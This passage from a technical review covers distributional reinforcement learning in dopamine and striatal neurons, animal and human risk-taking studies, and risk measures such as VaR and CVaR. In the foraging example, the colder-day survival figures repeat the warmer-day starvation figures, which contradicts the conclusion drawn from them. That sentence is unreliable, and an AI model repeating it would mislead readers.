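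In D1 neurons, the response to the variable odour should therefore differ more from the response to "nothing" than the response to the fixed odour does (5 against 4). In D2 neurons, it should differ less (3 against 4). Because of the reflection, both types of neuron should be more active for the variable odour than for the fixed one, so average firing should be slightly higher for variable rewards. Without the reflection, the higher D1 prediction and the lower D2 prediction would cancel out.

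Lowet and colleagues found the higher average firing in their main recordings. To test the two types separately, they imaged 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in four others. The distances between odours differed between D1 and D2 neurons as the model predicted. The model also best explained how licking changed when they switched either type on or off with light. A version that used quantiles instead of expectiles did about equally well, so these experiments don't show whether the striatum stores quantiles or expectiles.

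In the model, optimistic striatal neurons must form loops mainly with optimistic dopamine neurons, and pessimistic ones with pessimistic ones. Some crosstalk does little harm, but Dabney and colleagues found that the system learns only the mean if every predictor connects equally to every dopamine neuron. Nobody had traced such loops when Lowet and colleagues proposed the model. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, an October 2025 preprint from Uchida's group found that dopamine neurons calculate their errors from the input of D1 neurons. This supports the optimistic half of the proposed circuit. The pessimistic half also needs a route from D2 neurons back to dopamine neurons, which Lowet and colleagues suggest runs through the ventral pallidum.

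Newer evidence on how D1 and D2 neurons learn fits the reflected model less well. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded both types while mice learned to tell a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one. D1 neurons became more selective as the mice's behaviour did, while D2 neurons changed only modestly. The model predicts that D1 neurons learn about rewards first, but it gives D2 neurons a larger part in later discrimination. Daw and colleagues traced the change in D1 neurons mainly to a weakening of their excitatory responses, whereas in the model they learn mainly by strengthening. The study didn't vary the spread of rewards, so its result bears on the model's learning rule but not on the variance code.

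### Cortical neurons in monkeys

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) repeated the main tests of Dabney and colleagues in a different species and brain region. Two macaques chose between pictures that signalled different probabilities of a fixed reward. They had seen the pictures thousands of times and picked the better one on 98% of trials. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that contributes to decisions, 41 of 213 neurons behaved as if they carried prediction errors.

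Muller and colleagues measured the probability at which each neuron's response crossed its own average. These reversal points varied across neurons, and those measured in one half of the trials predicted those in the other half (correlation 0.44). Two different pictures represented each probability, and reversal points from one set of pictures predicted those from the other (0.41), so the neurons weren't just responding to particular images. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors when the outcome arrived also had more optimistic reversal points when the pictures appeared (0.41). More optimistic neurons tended to lie further forward, which might help optimistic cells in different regions connect.

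The correlations are moderate. Muller and colleagues also found no consistent diversity in two other parts of the prefrontal cortex, but they had only 26 and 7 suitable neurons from those regions, too few to support a conclusion either way.

They then looked for unequal learning from good and bad surprises. Dabney and colleagues had measured how strongly neurons respond to these surprises, but the theory also requires the neurons' predictions to change by different amounts. In a second experiment, two macaques tracked four pictures whose values changed every five to nine trials. After a good surprise, an optimistic neuron should raise its prediction sharply, so another good outcome should produce a much smaller error. A pessimistic neuron should adjust more after a bad surprise.

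Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 cingulate neurons and tested each on trials it hadn't been fitted to. The best model allowed both the responses and the learning rates to be unequal, and the worst allowed neither. A neuron's learning asymmetry in one half of the data predicted its asymmetry in the other half, with a correlation of 0.62. Neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises also tended to learn more from them, with a correlation of about 0.37. These results support unequal learning more directly than the human scans of Niv and colleagues, which showed no asymmetry in the brain's response to outcomes, but they come from one region in a few monkeys.

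### Reward size and delay together

Outside the laboratory, rewards vary in timing as well as size. Sousa (2024) extended the theory to cover both in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. In her model, predictors differ in their discount factor γ as well as in τ, so some give much less weight to delayed rewards than others.

A single predictor can't separate a reward's size from its delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 1.23 after three seconds are both worth 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.15, so two predictors with these different discount factors can together distinguish the rewards. A larger population can represent the probabilities of different sizes and delays.

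Sousa recorded dopamine neurons while mice smelled odours that predicted either 4.5 μL of water after various delays or a variable amount after three seconds. The neurons differed reliably in how steeply their responses fell with delay. She could decode the approximate probabilities of different reward sizes and times from 450 milliseconds of activity after an odour. On trials when the mice began to lick earlier, the decoded reward time was also earlier. This is one of the few links between the code and behaviour, but the correlation doesn't show that the mice used the code to time their licking.

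The published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one animal. No session yielded more than six neurons. The 450-millisecond map therefore combines recordings from different days and animals, and nobody has yet reconstructed it from neurons recorded simultaneously in one animal.

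The neurons' discount factors also shifted when Sousa removed the shortest or longest delay from the experiment. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account by the institute where she did the work, the optimistic neurons still stayed relatively optimistic and the pessimistic ones relatively pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues had predicted this kind of stable ordering. It would make a distribution easier for other neurons to decode, because the same cells would represent its pessimistic end in different situations.

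### Other explanations of the diversity

Neurons can differ for many reasons unrelated to probability. Dabney and colleagues simulated several of these in their task. In one simulation, every neuron had the same true reversal point, but its firing levelled off at high and low rates. To their surprise, noise made the neurons appear to have different reversal points, and the differences persisted across separate halves of the trials. However, the simulated neurons with higher reversal points had lower values of τ, the opposite of the pattern in real neurons. In another simulation, each neuron added a fixed amount to its response when a reward arrived. That produced diverse reversal points but no relationship with τ.

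The positive correlation between τ and reversal point is therefore the hardest result for these alternatives to explain, but it can also arise falsely from fitting straight lines to neurons whose true response curves flatten as rewards grow. Dabney and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more strongly curved function, and the correlation fell to 0.41 but remained significant. Muller and colleagues found a similar correlation in another species and another task, which is somewhat reassuring.

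Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, makes more of the curvature. He proposes that neurons learn with equal rates but from a transformed reward:

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

With n = 2, a typical value for neurons, U rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. The constant σ is the reward at which U reaches half its maximum. An agent choosing between a sure 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40 avoids risk when σ = 20, because the sure reward is worth 0.50 and the gamble averages 0.40. When σ = 60, the agent seeks risk, because the sure reward is worth 0.10 and the gamble about 0.15. Louie simulated such agents and fitted the two-rate rule to their choices. The rule fitted well, but the estimated learning rates were unequal even though the agents' true rates were equal.

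He also simulated neurons with different values of σ in the task with seven amounts of water. They had diverse reversal points, unequal slopes and the right correlation between the two. He could decode the reward distribution from 40 such neurons in four other simulated settings, where the rewards were spread symmetrically, skewed in either direction, or clustered in several peaks. Louie presents this as a way for the brain to learn distributions, so his model is an alternative to separate learning rates, not to distributional coding. The variety could arise simply because some dopamine neurons receive stronger reward signals than others.

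Louie's model is harder to reconcile with the data when the reward has only one size. Each neuron then learns the probability of the reward multiplied by the same U(R) for every odour, so it should place a 50% odour exactly halfway between a 10% odour and a 90% odour. Many dopamine neurons in the mice of Dabney and colleagues did not. Louie's model could explain these neurons only if the response to the odour were also curved. The unequal learning rates that Muller and colleagues found in monkeys also favour the two-rate rule, though none of their four models included a curved reward.

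The striatal recordings don't distinguish between the two. For a neuron with σ = 2 μL, Louie's formula gives a value of 0.80 for the fixed 4 μL and 0.70 for the variable reward. For a neuron with σ = 10 μL, the values are 0.14 and 0.15. Some neurons would therefore respond more to the fixed odour and others to the variable one, as Lowet and colleagues found.

Dopamine signals also vary with anatomy. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that separate populations of dopamine neurons carry different mixtures of information about rewards and behaviour. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that dopamine signals in one part of the striatum had lower reversal points than those elsewhere, as pessimistic neurons would, but leaves open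 whether distributional learning is the cause. If each part of the striatum received only one kind of signal, none would have a full distribution. Some evidence suggests that the signals are not divided this way. Lowet and colleagues found both D1 and D2 neurons that distinguished fixed from variable odours within the same small region, and Matias (2025), in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, argues that dopamine neurons with widespread connections supply a distributional signal to much of the striatum.

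The striatum may not store a distribution at all. The numbers in the table for the reflected model would be the same if D1 and D2 neurons tracked only the mean and a general signal of uncertainty raised the activity of both by 1. A uniform signal can't explain the neurons that preferred the fixed odours, but a signal that excited some neurons and inhibited others could. The dopamine recordings are more informative about whether the brain stores a distribution, because the expectiles that Dabney and colleagues measured were sensitive to the separate peaks in the rewards as well as to their mean and variance. A decisive test in the striatum would need odours for distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes, such as one with a rare large prize and one with a rare large loss.

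## Whether these distributions drive risky choice

The mice that Lowet and colleagues recorded had a neural code for variance but licked equally for fixed and variable rewards. An animal could carry such a code without using it to make choices. Testing whether animals use it requires giving them real gambles and then working out at what stage a preference for or against risk arises.

### Four places where a bias can enter

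The five predictors with τ of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 value the even gamble between 0 and 1 at exactly those numbers. An agent that averages these values gets 0.5, so it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 0.5. At least four changes would make it prefer the sure reward.

The agent could learn less from good surprises. If α⁺ halves in every predictor, the five predictions fall to 0.05, 0.14, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.82, which average 0.39. Or the agent could lose its most optimistic predictor, leaving the other four unchanged, with an average of 0.40. Extra pessimistic predictors would have a similar effect. Or all five predictors could be intact, but with a readout that counts the two most pessimistic ones twice, which gives 0.41.

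The fourth change is to planning. Suppose winning the gamble leads to a second choice, which the agent has to get right to collect the prize. If the agent assumes it will get this choice wrong one time in five, it scores the gamble at 0.40, even though it knows the exact odds of the first step.

| Where the bias enters | Score of the gamble | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning | 0.39 | Every neuron's prediction drifts down, over many trials |
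| Missing predictors | 0.40 | Optimistic neurons disappear or fall silent, and the others keep their predictions |
| Readout | 0.41 | Choices change at once when the animal's needs change, and no neuron's prediction does |
| Planning | 0.40 | Caution appears only when the outcome depends on later choices |

All four agents take the sure 0.5, so they can't be distinguished by their choices here. A single recording session might not distinguish the first two either, because five predictors whose values have fallen look much like a population that has lost its highest predictors. An experimenter would have to record the same neurons before and after the change. Testing for pessimistic planning requires a task with at least two steps. The gambling experiments below all use single choices, so they can test only for the other three.

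### Averaging the two tails

The most direct evidence on the readout comes from the experiment in which Lowet and colleagues used light to excite (12 mice) or inhibit (13 mice) striatal neurons, targeting either D1 or D2 neurons in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens. The light came on for the two seconds between the end of an odour and the arrival of water, and the researchers measured licking in the last of those seconds.

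To predict the result, they fixed the affected neurons in their reflected expectile model at one end of the range, 0 or 8 μL (the largest reward in this experiment). They left the other neurons unchanged and used the average of all the predictors as the mouse's estimate of the reward. The model captured the general tendency of D1 neurons to promote licking and of D2 neurons to suppress it. It also captured much of the variation in the effect between odours.

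This is decent evidence that the mice combined both tails. If licking depended only on the pessimistic D2 neurons, manipulating D1 neurons should not have changed it. Averaging the D1 and D2 predictions also explains the equal licking for the fixed and variable odours. In the earlier example, the predictions for the variable odour were 5 and 3 μL, which average 4 μL, the same as for the fixed odour. A mouse that used only its D2 neurons would have valued the variable odour at 3 μL.

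But Lowet and colleagues compared models that differed in how neurons encode the distribution, and they assumed the averaging step, so their experiment didn't test an average against a cautious readout. A mouse might average both tails when deciding how eagerly to lick but give more weight to the lower one when deciding whether to gamble. Lowet and colleagues themselves suggest that risk-sensitive behaviour might draw mainly on one of the two populations.

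### Gambles in rats and mice

Zalocusky, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making*, had rats choose between two levers that delivered the same average amount of sugar water. The safe lever always delivered 50 μL. The risky lever delivered 10 μL with 75% probability and 170 μL with 25% probability. Each day the rats made 50 forced choices, with only one lever available, and then 200 free choices.

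Individual rats had stable preferences. Of the 62 rats in the main stimulation experiment, 46 were risk averse and 16 were risk seeking. Both groups gambled more after a large reward than after a small one. They reacted similarly to large rewards, but small rewards deterred the risk-averse rats from choosing the risky lever much more than they deterred the risk-seeking rats.

Zalocusky and colleagues recorded the combined activity of D2 cells in the nucleus accumbens of six rats. In the second before a choice, this activity was higher if the last gamble had gone badly, and higher if the rat was about to choose the safe option. It was also higher after a bad gamble on forced trials, when the rat had no choice to make, so it wasn't just a sign of the coming decision. The size of the response to losses accounted for 86% of the variation in risk preference between rats, though with six rats that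 figure could easily be too high.

Stimulating the D2 cells during the one-second decision period made risk-seeking rats gamble less. It had no clear effect on risk-averse rats, perhaps because they gambled less to begin with. In six risk-seeking rats, the effect appeared only on trials with stimulation, and the same stimulation at the time of the reward had much less effect. Pramipexole, a drug that mimics dopamine at D2-type receptors, increased gambling when infused into the nucleus accumbens but not into the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

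The timing matters because a change in learning would have shown up on later trials. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (2023), which models the same circuit, also interprets the result as a change in choice, not learning. Stimulation counted against the risky lever in particular, as giving more weight to bad outcomes would. Lowering the value of both levers by the same amount would not have changed the rats' preference between them.

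None of this requires a stored distribution, however. A rat that keeps only one running average per lever, with a learning rate of 0.2, would lower its estimate for the risky lever from 50 to 42 μL after a 10 μL reward and switch to the safe one. The D2 signal could be a short-lived memory of the last loss. Zalocusky and colleagues didn't vary the spread of the rewards, and they recorded the summed activity of many cells, which would hide any differences between pessimistic and optimistic cells.

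In *Direct and indirect striatal projecting neurons exert strategy-dependent effects on decision-making*, Rodriguez, Naudé and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of D2 neurons on choice depends on the animal's strategy. If these neurons always represented the bad end of the distribution, exciting them should make any animal more cautious, regardless of strategy. The researchers trained 168 mice to choose among four holes, where an unlucky choice led to a time-out. They defined net return as the average number of pellets minus the pellets a mouse could expect to miss during time-outs.

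| Hole | Pellets if lucky | Chance of pellets | Time-out if unlucky | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 90% | 5 s | 0.89 |
| P2 | 2 | 80% | 10 s | 1.52 |
| P3 | 3 | 50% | 30 s | 0.60 |
| P4 | 4 | 40% | 40 s | −0.32 |

The mice fell along a continuum between three strategies. "Risk-averse" mice preferred P1, "Optimizers" preferred P2, and "Explorers" had no strong preference. Once preferences had settled, Rodriguez and colleagues used a drug to make either D1 or D2 neurons more excitable for a whole session. The targeted neurons carried an artificial receptor for the drug. Control mice without the receptor got the same injection.

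The clearest effects came from the dorsomedial striatum, a region above the nucleus accumbens. With more excitable D1 neurons, mice that had favoured the two safer holes (P1 and P2) chose them less, and Optimizers accounted for most of this drop. In a model of the mice's choices, a greater taste for risk explained the change. With more excitable D2 neurons, Optimizers also chose the safer holes less, but the other mice chose them more. In the model, both changes came from large rewards seeming more valuable, which can push choices in opposite directions depending on how a mouse feels about risk and time-outs.

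In the nucleus accumbens, exciting D1 neurons didn't change the mice's choices, and exciting D2 neurons had the same effect as in the dorsomedial striatum, but weaker. In the dorsolateral striatum, exciting either type of neuron didn't affect choice.

These results count against the simplest version of the idea, in which D1 activity means optimism and D2 activity means caution everywhere in the striatum, but only weakly against the reflected model, which concerns the nucleus accumbens. The task is also a poor test of risk preference, because the holes differ in average return and waiting time as well as risk. Most of the manipulations made the mice complete fewer trials, which makes the fitted parameters noisier. The fitted model also calculates each hole's value from its true odds, so it can't show what the mice had learned or how they stored it.

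### Surprise just before a choice

If dopamine signals prediction errors and also shifts the balance between D1 and D2 neurons, a pleasant surprise just before a choice should make people take more risks. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, tested this with 27 people who chose between pictures for points. Two pictures gave 60 points on average and two gave 40. Within each pair, one picture was risky (standard deviation 20 points) and the other was safe (standard deviation 5 points).

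Before the pictures appear, a player who knows the game expects about 50 points. Seeing the two good pictures raises that to 60, a prediction error of +10, and seeing the two bad ones produces an error of −10. In the model of Moeller and colleagues, the player stores a mean Q and a spread S for each picture, and scores it as

A = Q + tanh(ωδ) · S

Here δ is the error caused by seeing the pictures, and ω sets how strongly it matters. The function tanh keeps the weight on the spread between −1 and 1. The player learns S with a second prediction error, by comparing the size of each surprise with the size it expected:

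S ← S + α(|R − Q| − S)

This settles at the average distance of rewards from the mean, about 16 points for the risky pictures and 4 for the safe ones. If an error of +10 gives a weight of 0.2, the good risky picture scores 63.2 and the good safe one 60.8, so the player gambles. For the bad pictures the weight is −0.2, so the risky one scores 36.8 and the safe one 39.2, and the player chooses the safe one.

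People did favour the risky picture when both pictures were good and the safe picture when both were bad. The rate of risky choice differed by about 12 percentage points between the two situations (p = 0.0016). This difference emerged more slowly than the preference for good pictures over bad ones, as expected if people need time to learn the spread of outcomes.

Across all choices, the two-rate rule fit very slightly better than this model by a standard measure. But when Moeller and colleagues simulated players with the fitted parameters, their model reproduced the switch from boldness to caution and the two-rate rule didn't. The study used only behavioural data, and I would be more confident in the mechanism if they had also measured dopamine.

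A mean and a spread contain far less information than a full distribution. A player who stored only these two numbers couldn't tell the trap with a rare loss of 9 from the lottery with a rare prize of 10.

Like Zalocusky and colleagues, Moeller and colleagues place the bias at the moment of choice. But Erdman, Gouwy and colleagues conclude in *Experience-based risk taking is primarily shaped by prior learning* that in people, the learning beforehand matters more than the decision itself. A bias could enter at both stages.

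### Curved utility, hunger and the hot stove

Economists usually explain attitudes to risk without reference to learning. In their account, people and animals maximise average utility, and utility needn't grow in proportion to the reward. If a second drink is worth less than the first, one guaranteed drink has a higher average utility than an even chance of two or none.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured such a curve in two monkeys. Bars on a screen showed the monkeys how much juice each option could give. For each gamble, the researchers looked for the sure amount that a monkey found equally attractive. On one day, one monkey found an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 mL as attractive as a sure 0.76 mL, so 0.76 mL lay halfway up its utility scale. Gambles between 0.1 and 0.76 mL, and between 0.76 and 1.2 mL, then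 gave the points one quarter and three quarters of the way up.

The finished curves were steepest in the middle. Both monkeys sought risk when the gamble was between 0.1 and 0.4 mL and avoided it when the gamble was between 0.9 and 1.2 mL. The curves also predicted their choices in 12 new gambles.

The dopamine neurons' responses followed the same curve. Stauffer and colleagues recorded 83 of these neurons while the monkeys received three gambles, each with a better outcome 0.15 mL above that gamble's average. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the better outcome in the middle gamble, where the curve is steep, as in the other two. Their responses to the worse outcomes showed no reliable pattern across the population.

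A curved utility function needs no stored distribution, because the brain can convert each reward to utility when it arrives and keep a running average. Stauffer and colleagues found that the dopamine responses were sufficient to train a simple learner of this kind. Curved utility is therefore a serious alternative explanation wherever rewards differ in size. However, it fitted less well than models that changed the learning process in the human gambling studies by Niv and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. Moeller and colleagues also tried several utility curves, and one that was steep at both ends and flat in the middle reproduced the switch between boldness and caution, but it fitted the choices clearly worse overall.

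The second rival explanation is the energy budget rule from foraging theory. Suppose a bird can feed at two patches that both supply an average of 33 units of food a day, with a standard deviation of 2 at one and 6 at the other. If it needs 30 units to survive the night and daily totals follow a bell curve, it starves 7% of the time at the steady patch and 31% of the time at the variable one. On a colder day when it needs 36 units, it survives 7% of the time at the steady patch and 31% of the time at the variable one. The bird should therefore choose the steady patch on the warmer day and the variable patch on the colder day, even though the distribution of food at each patch is the same on both days.

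Miller, Thomé and Cowen (2013) review evidence in *Intersection of effort and risk* that rats, like juncos, shift in this way. The preference for variable rewards was stronger in rats that had to run in stiff wheels than in rats with easy wheels, and stronger in rats on low-calorie food than in rats on high-calorie food.

Of the three rival explanations, this one most needs something like a stored distribution. A bird that knows only the two averages has no basis for switching, so it also needs at least the spread and a readout that depends on its reserves. But the switch alone doesn't prove that the bird has these, because hunger could also change how much a large meal is worth, or the bird could relearn the value of each patch after the weather turns cold. A switch on the first choice after the cold sets in would be convincing evidence.

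Hunger also can't explain most of the other results in this section. The choices of Stauffer's monkeys didn't depend on how much juice they had already drunk that day, and the participants in Moeller's experiment weren't playing for food.

The third rival explanation is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. It can arise in an agent that stores one average per option, learns equally from good and bad surprises at a rate of 0.2, and always picks the option with the higher value. Suppose the agent starts by valuing the even gamble at 0.5 and tries it. If it loses, the value falls to 0.4, and it takes the sure 0.5 from then on. If it wins, it keeps playing, but it will eventually lose four times in a row, which is enough to push the value below 0.5 from any starting point. The agent corrects overestimates of the gamble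 by playing it, but once it underestimates the gamble it stops playing and has no way to correct the error.

This agent comes to look thoroughly risk averse without a bias in any of the four places. Forcing it to sample the gamble would reveal this, because its avoidance should then fade. Zalocusky and colleagues ran forced trials every day, yet many of their rats still avoided the risky lever. When the averages are equal, the effect also produces only avoidance, so it can't explain risk-seeking rats or people who gamble on good pictures. Moeller and colleagues checked for this sampling bias by simulating a simple learner of averages, which didn't reproduce their result.

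### People who learned the shape of a gamble

The best evidence that stored distributions are used to make choices comes from humans. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, Rosenberg and Eldar (2025) compared two tasks in which people learned about treasure chests with different spreads of outcomes, either by watching outcomes appear or by choosing chests and learning from the results. Participants also estimated each chest's outcomes and worth, and predicted how happy it would make them. A later version of the preprint, *Distributional Learning is Associated with Modified Risk Preferences* (2025), includes a first study with about 160 people and a replication with 211.

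People learned much more about the spread of outcomes by watching than by choosing. On a scale where 0 means their reports ignored differences in variance, they scored 0.83 in the first study and 0.80 in the replication when they watched, compared with 0.25 and 0.33 when they chose. They also learned whether a chest's outcomes were lopsided, which the mean and spread don't show.

After watching, people in the first study preferred the variable chest when the average outcome was a loss and the steady chest when it was a gain. This pattern is central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, and usually appears when people read the odds instead of learning them. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the replication, people were again cautious about gains, but risk-seeking about losses appeared only in predicted happiness, not in choices.

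In the first study, the pattern reversed after people learned by choosing. They avoided variable chests when the average was low and sought them when it was high, as Moeller and colleagues had found in a similar task. The replication showed the same trend, but only the risk seeking at high averages was significant.

Everyone who saw low-average chests in one task saw high-average chests in the other, so the same people leaned towards variable chests both after watching and when choosing. A habit carried over from one task to the next could therefore explain part of the reversal. The analyses adjust for which task came first, but this doesn't fully rule out such a habit.

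The modelling tests more directly what people store. In the preferred model, a person stores the distribution and applies a utility curve to each possible outcome when choosing. The supplement to the preprint compares this with a simpler model that stores only two numbers per chest, the average outcome and the average utility. The distribution model fitted better in both samples, scoring 3,143 against 3,234 in the first and 4,962 against 5,030 in the second (lower is better). The simpler model would be enough to explain the results from Stauffer's monkeys, but it doesn't seem to be enough here.

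If the model is right, the bias enters at the readout, but the readout does not overweight the worst outcomes. An agent that overweighted them would avoid variance among losses as well as gains, whereas the people who had watched the chests in the first study sought variance when they expected to lose.

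## Scoring a distribution cautiously, for one decision and for several

Rosenberg and Eldar's participants didn't seem to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but engineers who want an agent to avoid rare disasters usually design a readout that does. Several such readouts exist, and they can rank the same gambles in opposite orders. When the agent makes more than one decision, a single readout can also produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on how the agent applies it over time.

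### Scores for a single decision

The simplest cautious score is the mean minus a penalty for variance:

score = mean − c · variance

The trap (1 with 95% probability, −9 with 5%) and the lottery (10 with 5% probability, otherwise 0) both have a variance of 4.75, so they receive the same penalty. A strong penalty also leads to absurd choices. With c = 0.2, the lottery scores −0.45, so the agent would turn down a ticket that is free and pays 0 at worst.

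Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the distribution. At α = 0.1, the trap has a VaR of 1 because the disaster makes up only the bottom 5% of outcomes. VaR would still be 1 if the loss were 9,000 instead of 9.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the outcomes in the worst share α. If q(u) is the u-quantile of the return Z, then

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

To compute the CVaR of a short list of outcomes, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, sort the outcomes from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches α, counting only as much of the last outcome's probability as they need. At α = 0.1, the trap's −9 and 1 each make up half of the worst tenth, so the CVaR is their average, −4. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

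CVaR ignores everything above the cut-off. At α = 0.1 it gives the lottery the same score as a sure 0. A wider family of scores avoids this by giving every quantile some weight:

score = ∫₀¹ w(u) q(u) du

The weights w average to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and CVaR puts a weight of 1/α on quantiles below α and none on the rest. Researchers call these scores distortion risk measures, or spectral risk measures if a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. Any spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) notes that the probability weighting in prospect theory is also a distortion measure, although the full theory adds other elements.

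| Option | Mean | Mean − 0.1 × variance | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Half mean, half CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Even gamble | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lottery | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trap | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1 | −4 | −1.75 |

VaR ranks the trap first and CVaR ranks it last.

### Coherence

Gagne and Dayan favour CVaR partly because it is coherent, a term the mathematician Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in the 1990s for scores that meet four conditions. If one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, it must score at least as high. Adding a sure amount to an option must raise its score by that amount. Doubling every outcome must double the score. Finally, two options held together must score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores, so the score never penalises spreading a stake over several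 gambles.

The variance penalty breaks the first condition because it can score the free lottery ticket lower than no ticket. It also breaks the third, because doubling the outcomes quadruples the variance.

VaR breaks the fourth. Suppose α = 0.08 and an agent can choose either one trap at double stakes (2 or −18) or two independent traps at normal stakes. Spreading the stake ought to be safer, because two traps rarely fail together. Yet the pair has a VaR of −8, because the chance that at least one trap fails is 9.75%, just above 8%. The doubled trap fails only 5% of the time, so its VaR is 2. An agent that maximises VaR therefore puts its whole stake on one trap. CVaR is −10.5 for the doubled trap and −8.3 for the pair, so an agent that maximises CVaR spreads its stake.

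CVaR meets all four conditions because it equals the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the opponent raises the trap's chance of disaster from 5% to 50%, which gives −4 again. When an agent scores two gambles together, the opponent must use one set of altered probabilities for both. When the agent scores them separately, the opponent can choose the worst set for each, so the separate scores can't add up to more than the joint score. Expectiles with τ below 0.5 are coherent for the same reason, but with a different limit on the opponent.

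### Reading CVaR from learned quantiles

An agent that has learned evenly spaced quantiles can estimate CVaR by averaging the lowest ones. If it stores 20 quantiles of the trap, at τ = 0.025, 0.075 and so on, the lowest is −9 and the other nineteen are 1. For α = 0.1, it averages the lowest two and gets the correct CVaR of −4.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed list of quantiles. Their neural network takes a value of τ and the screen image as input, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return for each action. During training, the program draws τ at random between 0 and 1. To choose an action, it draws 32 values, averages the resulting quantiles for each action, and takes the action with the highest average.

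The range from which the program draws τ determines how cautiously it scores each action. It estimates the mean if it draws τ between 0 and 1, and CVaR at α = 0.1 if it draws only between 0 and 0.1. Other sampling patterns give other distortion measures. The choice of score also affects what the network learns, because the training rule assumes that the program will use the same score to choose its next action. If an engineer lowers α after training, the stored distributions still describe the outcomes of the old, less cautious policy.

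Dabney and colleagues tried several readouts on six Atari games. Two risk-averse versions clearly beat the risk-neutral program on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of the two, with α = 0.1, did somewhat worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six games. They suggest that caution may keep the player alive longer, which in many games means more points. Because they compared average scores, their results show that a cautious readout can raise the mean, but not how well it prevents very low scores.

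A small α also means that the score depends on few data. Out of 1,000 returns, only ten fall in the worst 1%. Even if those outcomes vary no more than the rest, estimating their mean as accurately as the overall mean takes about a hundred times as many returns. The problem is worse when disasters are rare. An agent that tries the trap 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the −9, in which case every CVaR it computes from those tries is 1. An implicit quantile network will output a number for τ = 0.001 even if its training data include no outcome that rare, but that number is an extrapolation.

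Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem when they learn only from the worst episodes. With α = 0.05, they use one episode in twenty. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) lists this inefficiency among the drawbacks of such methods, along with "blindness to success", meaning that they tend to overlook good strategies because they discard the successful episodes.

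### A plan the agent abandons

Gagne and Dayan use a small decision tree to show what can go wrong when an agent applies CVaR to several decisions. The agent starts in state A, where going left gives a certain loss of 4. If it goes right, it gets 2 with 90% probability and reaches state B with 10% probability. At B it can choose a certain 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10% probability.

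With α = 0.1, the two plans that begin by going right score as follows:

| Choice at B | Outcomes seen from A | CVaR from A | Outcomes seen from B | CVaR from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −2 (1%), 1 (9%), 2 (90%) | 0.7 | −2 (10%), 1 (90%) | −2 |
| Sure 0 | 0 (10%), 2 (90%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From A, the best plan is to gamble at B. The agent reaches B only in the unlucky 10% of cases, so B's outcomes make up the entire worst tenth, and the plan is scored by their average, which is 0.7 for the gamble. But if the agent recalculates CVaR at B, it counts only the worst tenth of the outcomes possible from there. The gamble then scores −2, so the agent takes the sure 0.

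Gagne and Dayan call this fixed CVaR, because the agent uses the same α at every state. Implicit quantile networks choose this way. The method is time inconsistent, meaning that the agent doesn't carry out the plan it judged best earlier. A program that learns from its own behaviour would predict that it will abandon its plan, so from A it would score going right at 0, but it still couldn't get the 0.7. The fixed agent gives up 0.07 on average, measured from A, but it never suffers the −2, so its behaviour isn't simply an error.

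Precommitted CVaR, called static CVaR in much of the technical literature, is evaluated from the starting point. To stick to its plan, the agent adjusts α after each step, multiplying it by the factor that the imaginary opponent would apply to the probability of what just happened. The opponent multiplies the 10% chance of reaching B by ten, so α rises from 0.1 to 1 and the agent maximises the ordinary mean at B. Good luck lowers α and makes the agent more cautious.

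Nested CVaR works backwards from the end. The agent scores the last stage by CVaR, treats that score as if it were an outcome of the stage before, and applies CVaR again:

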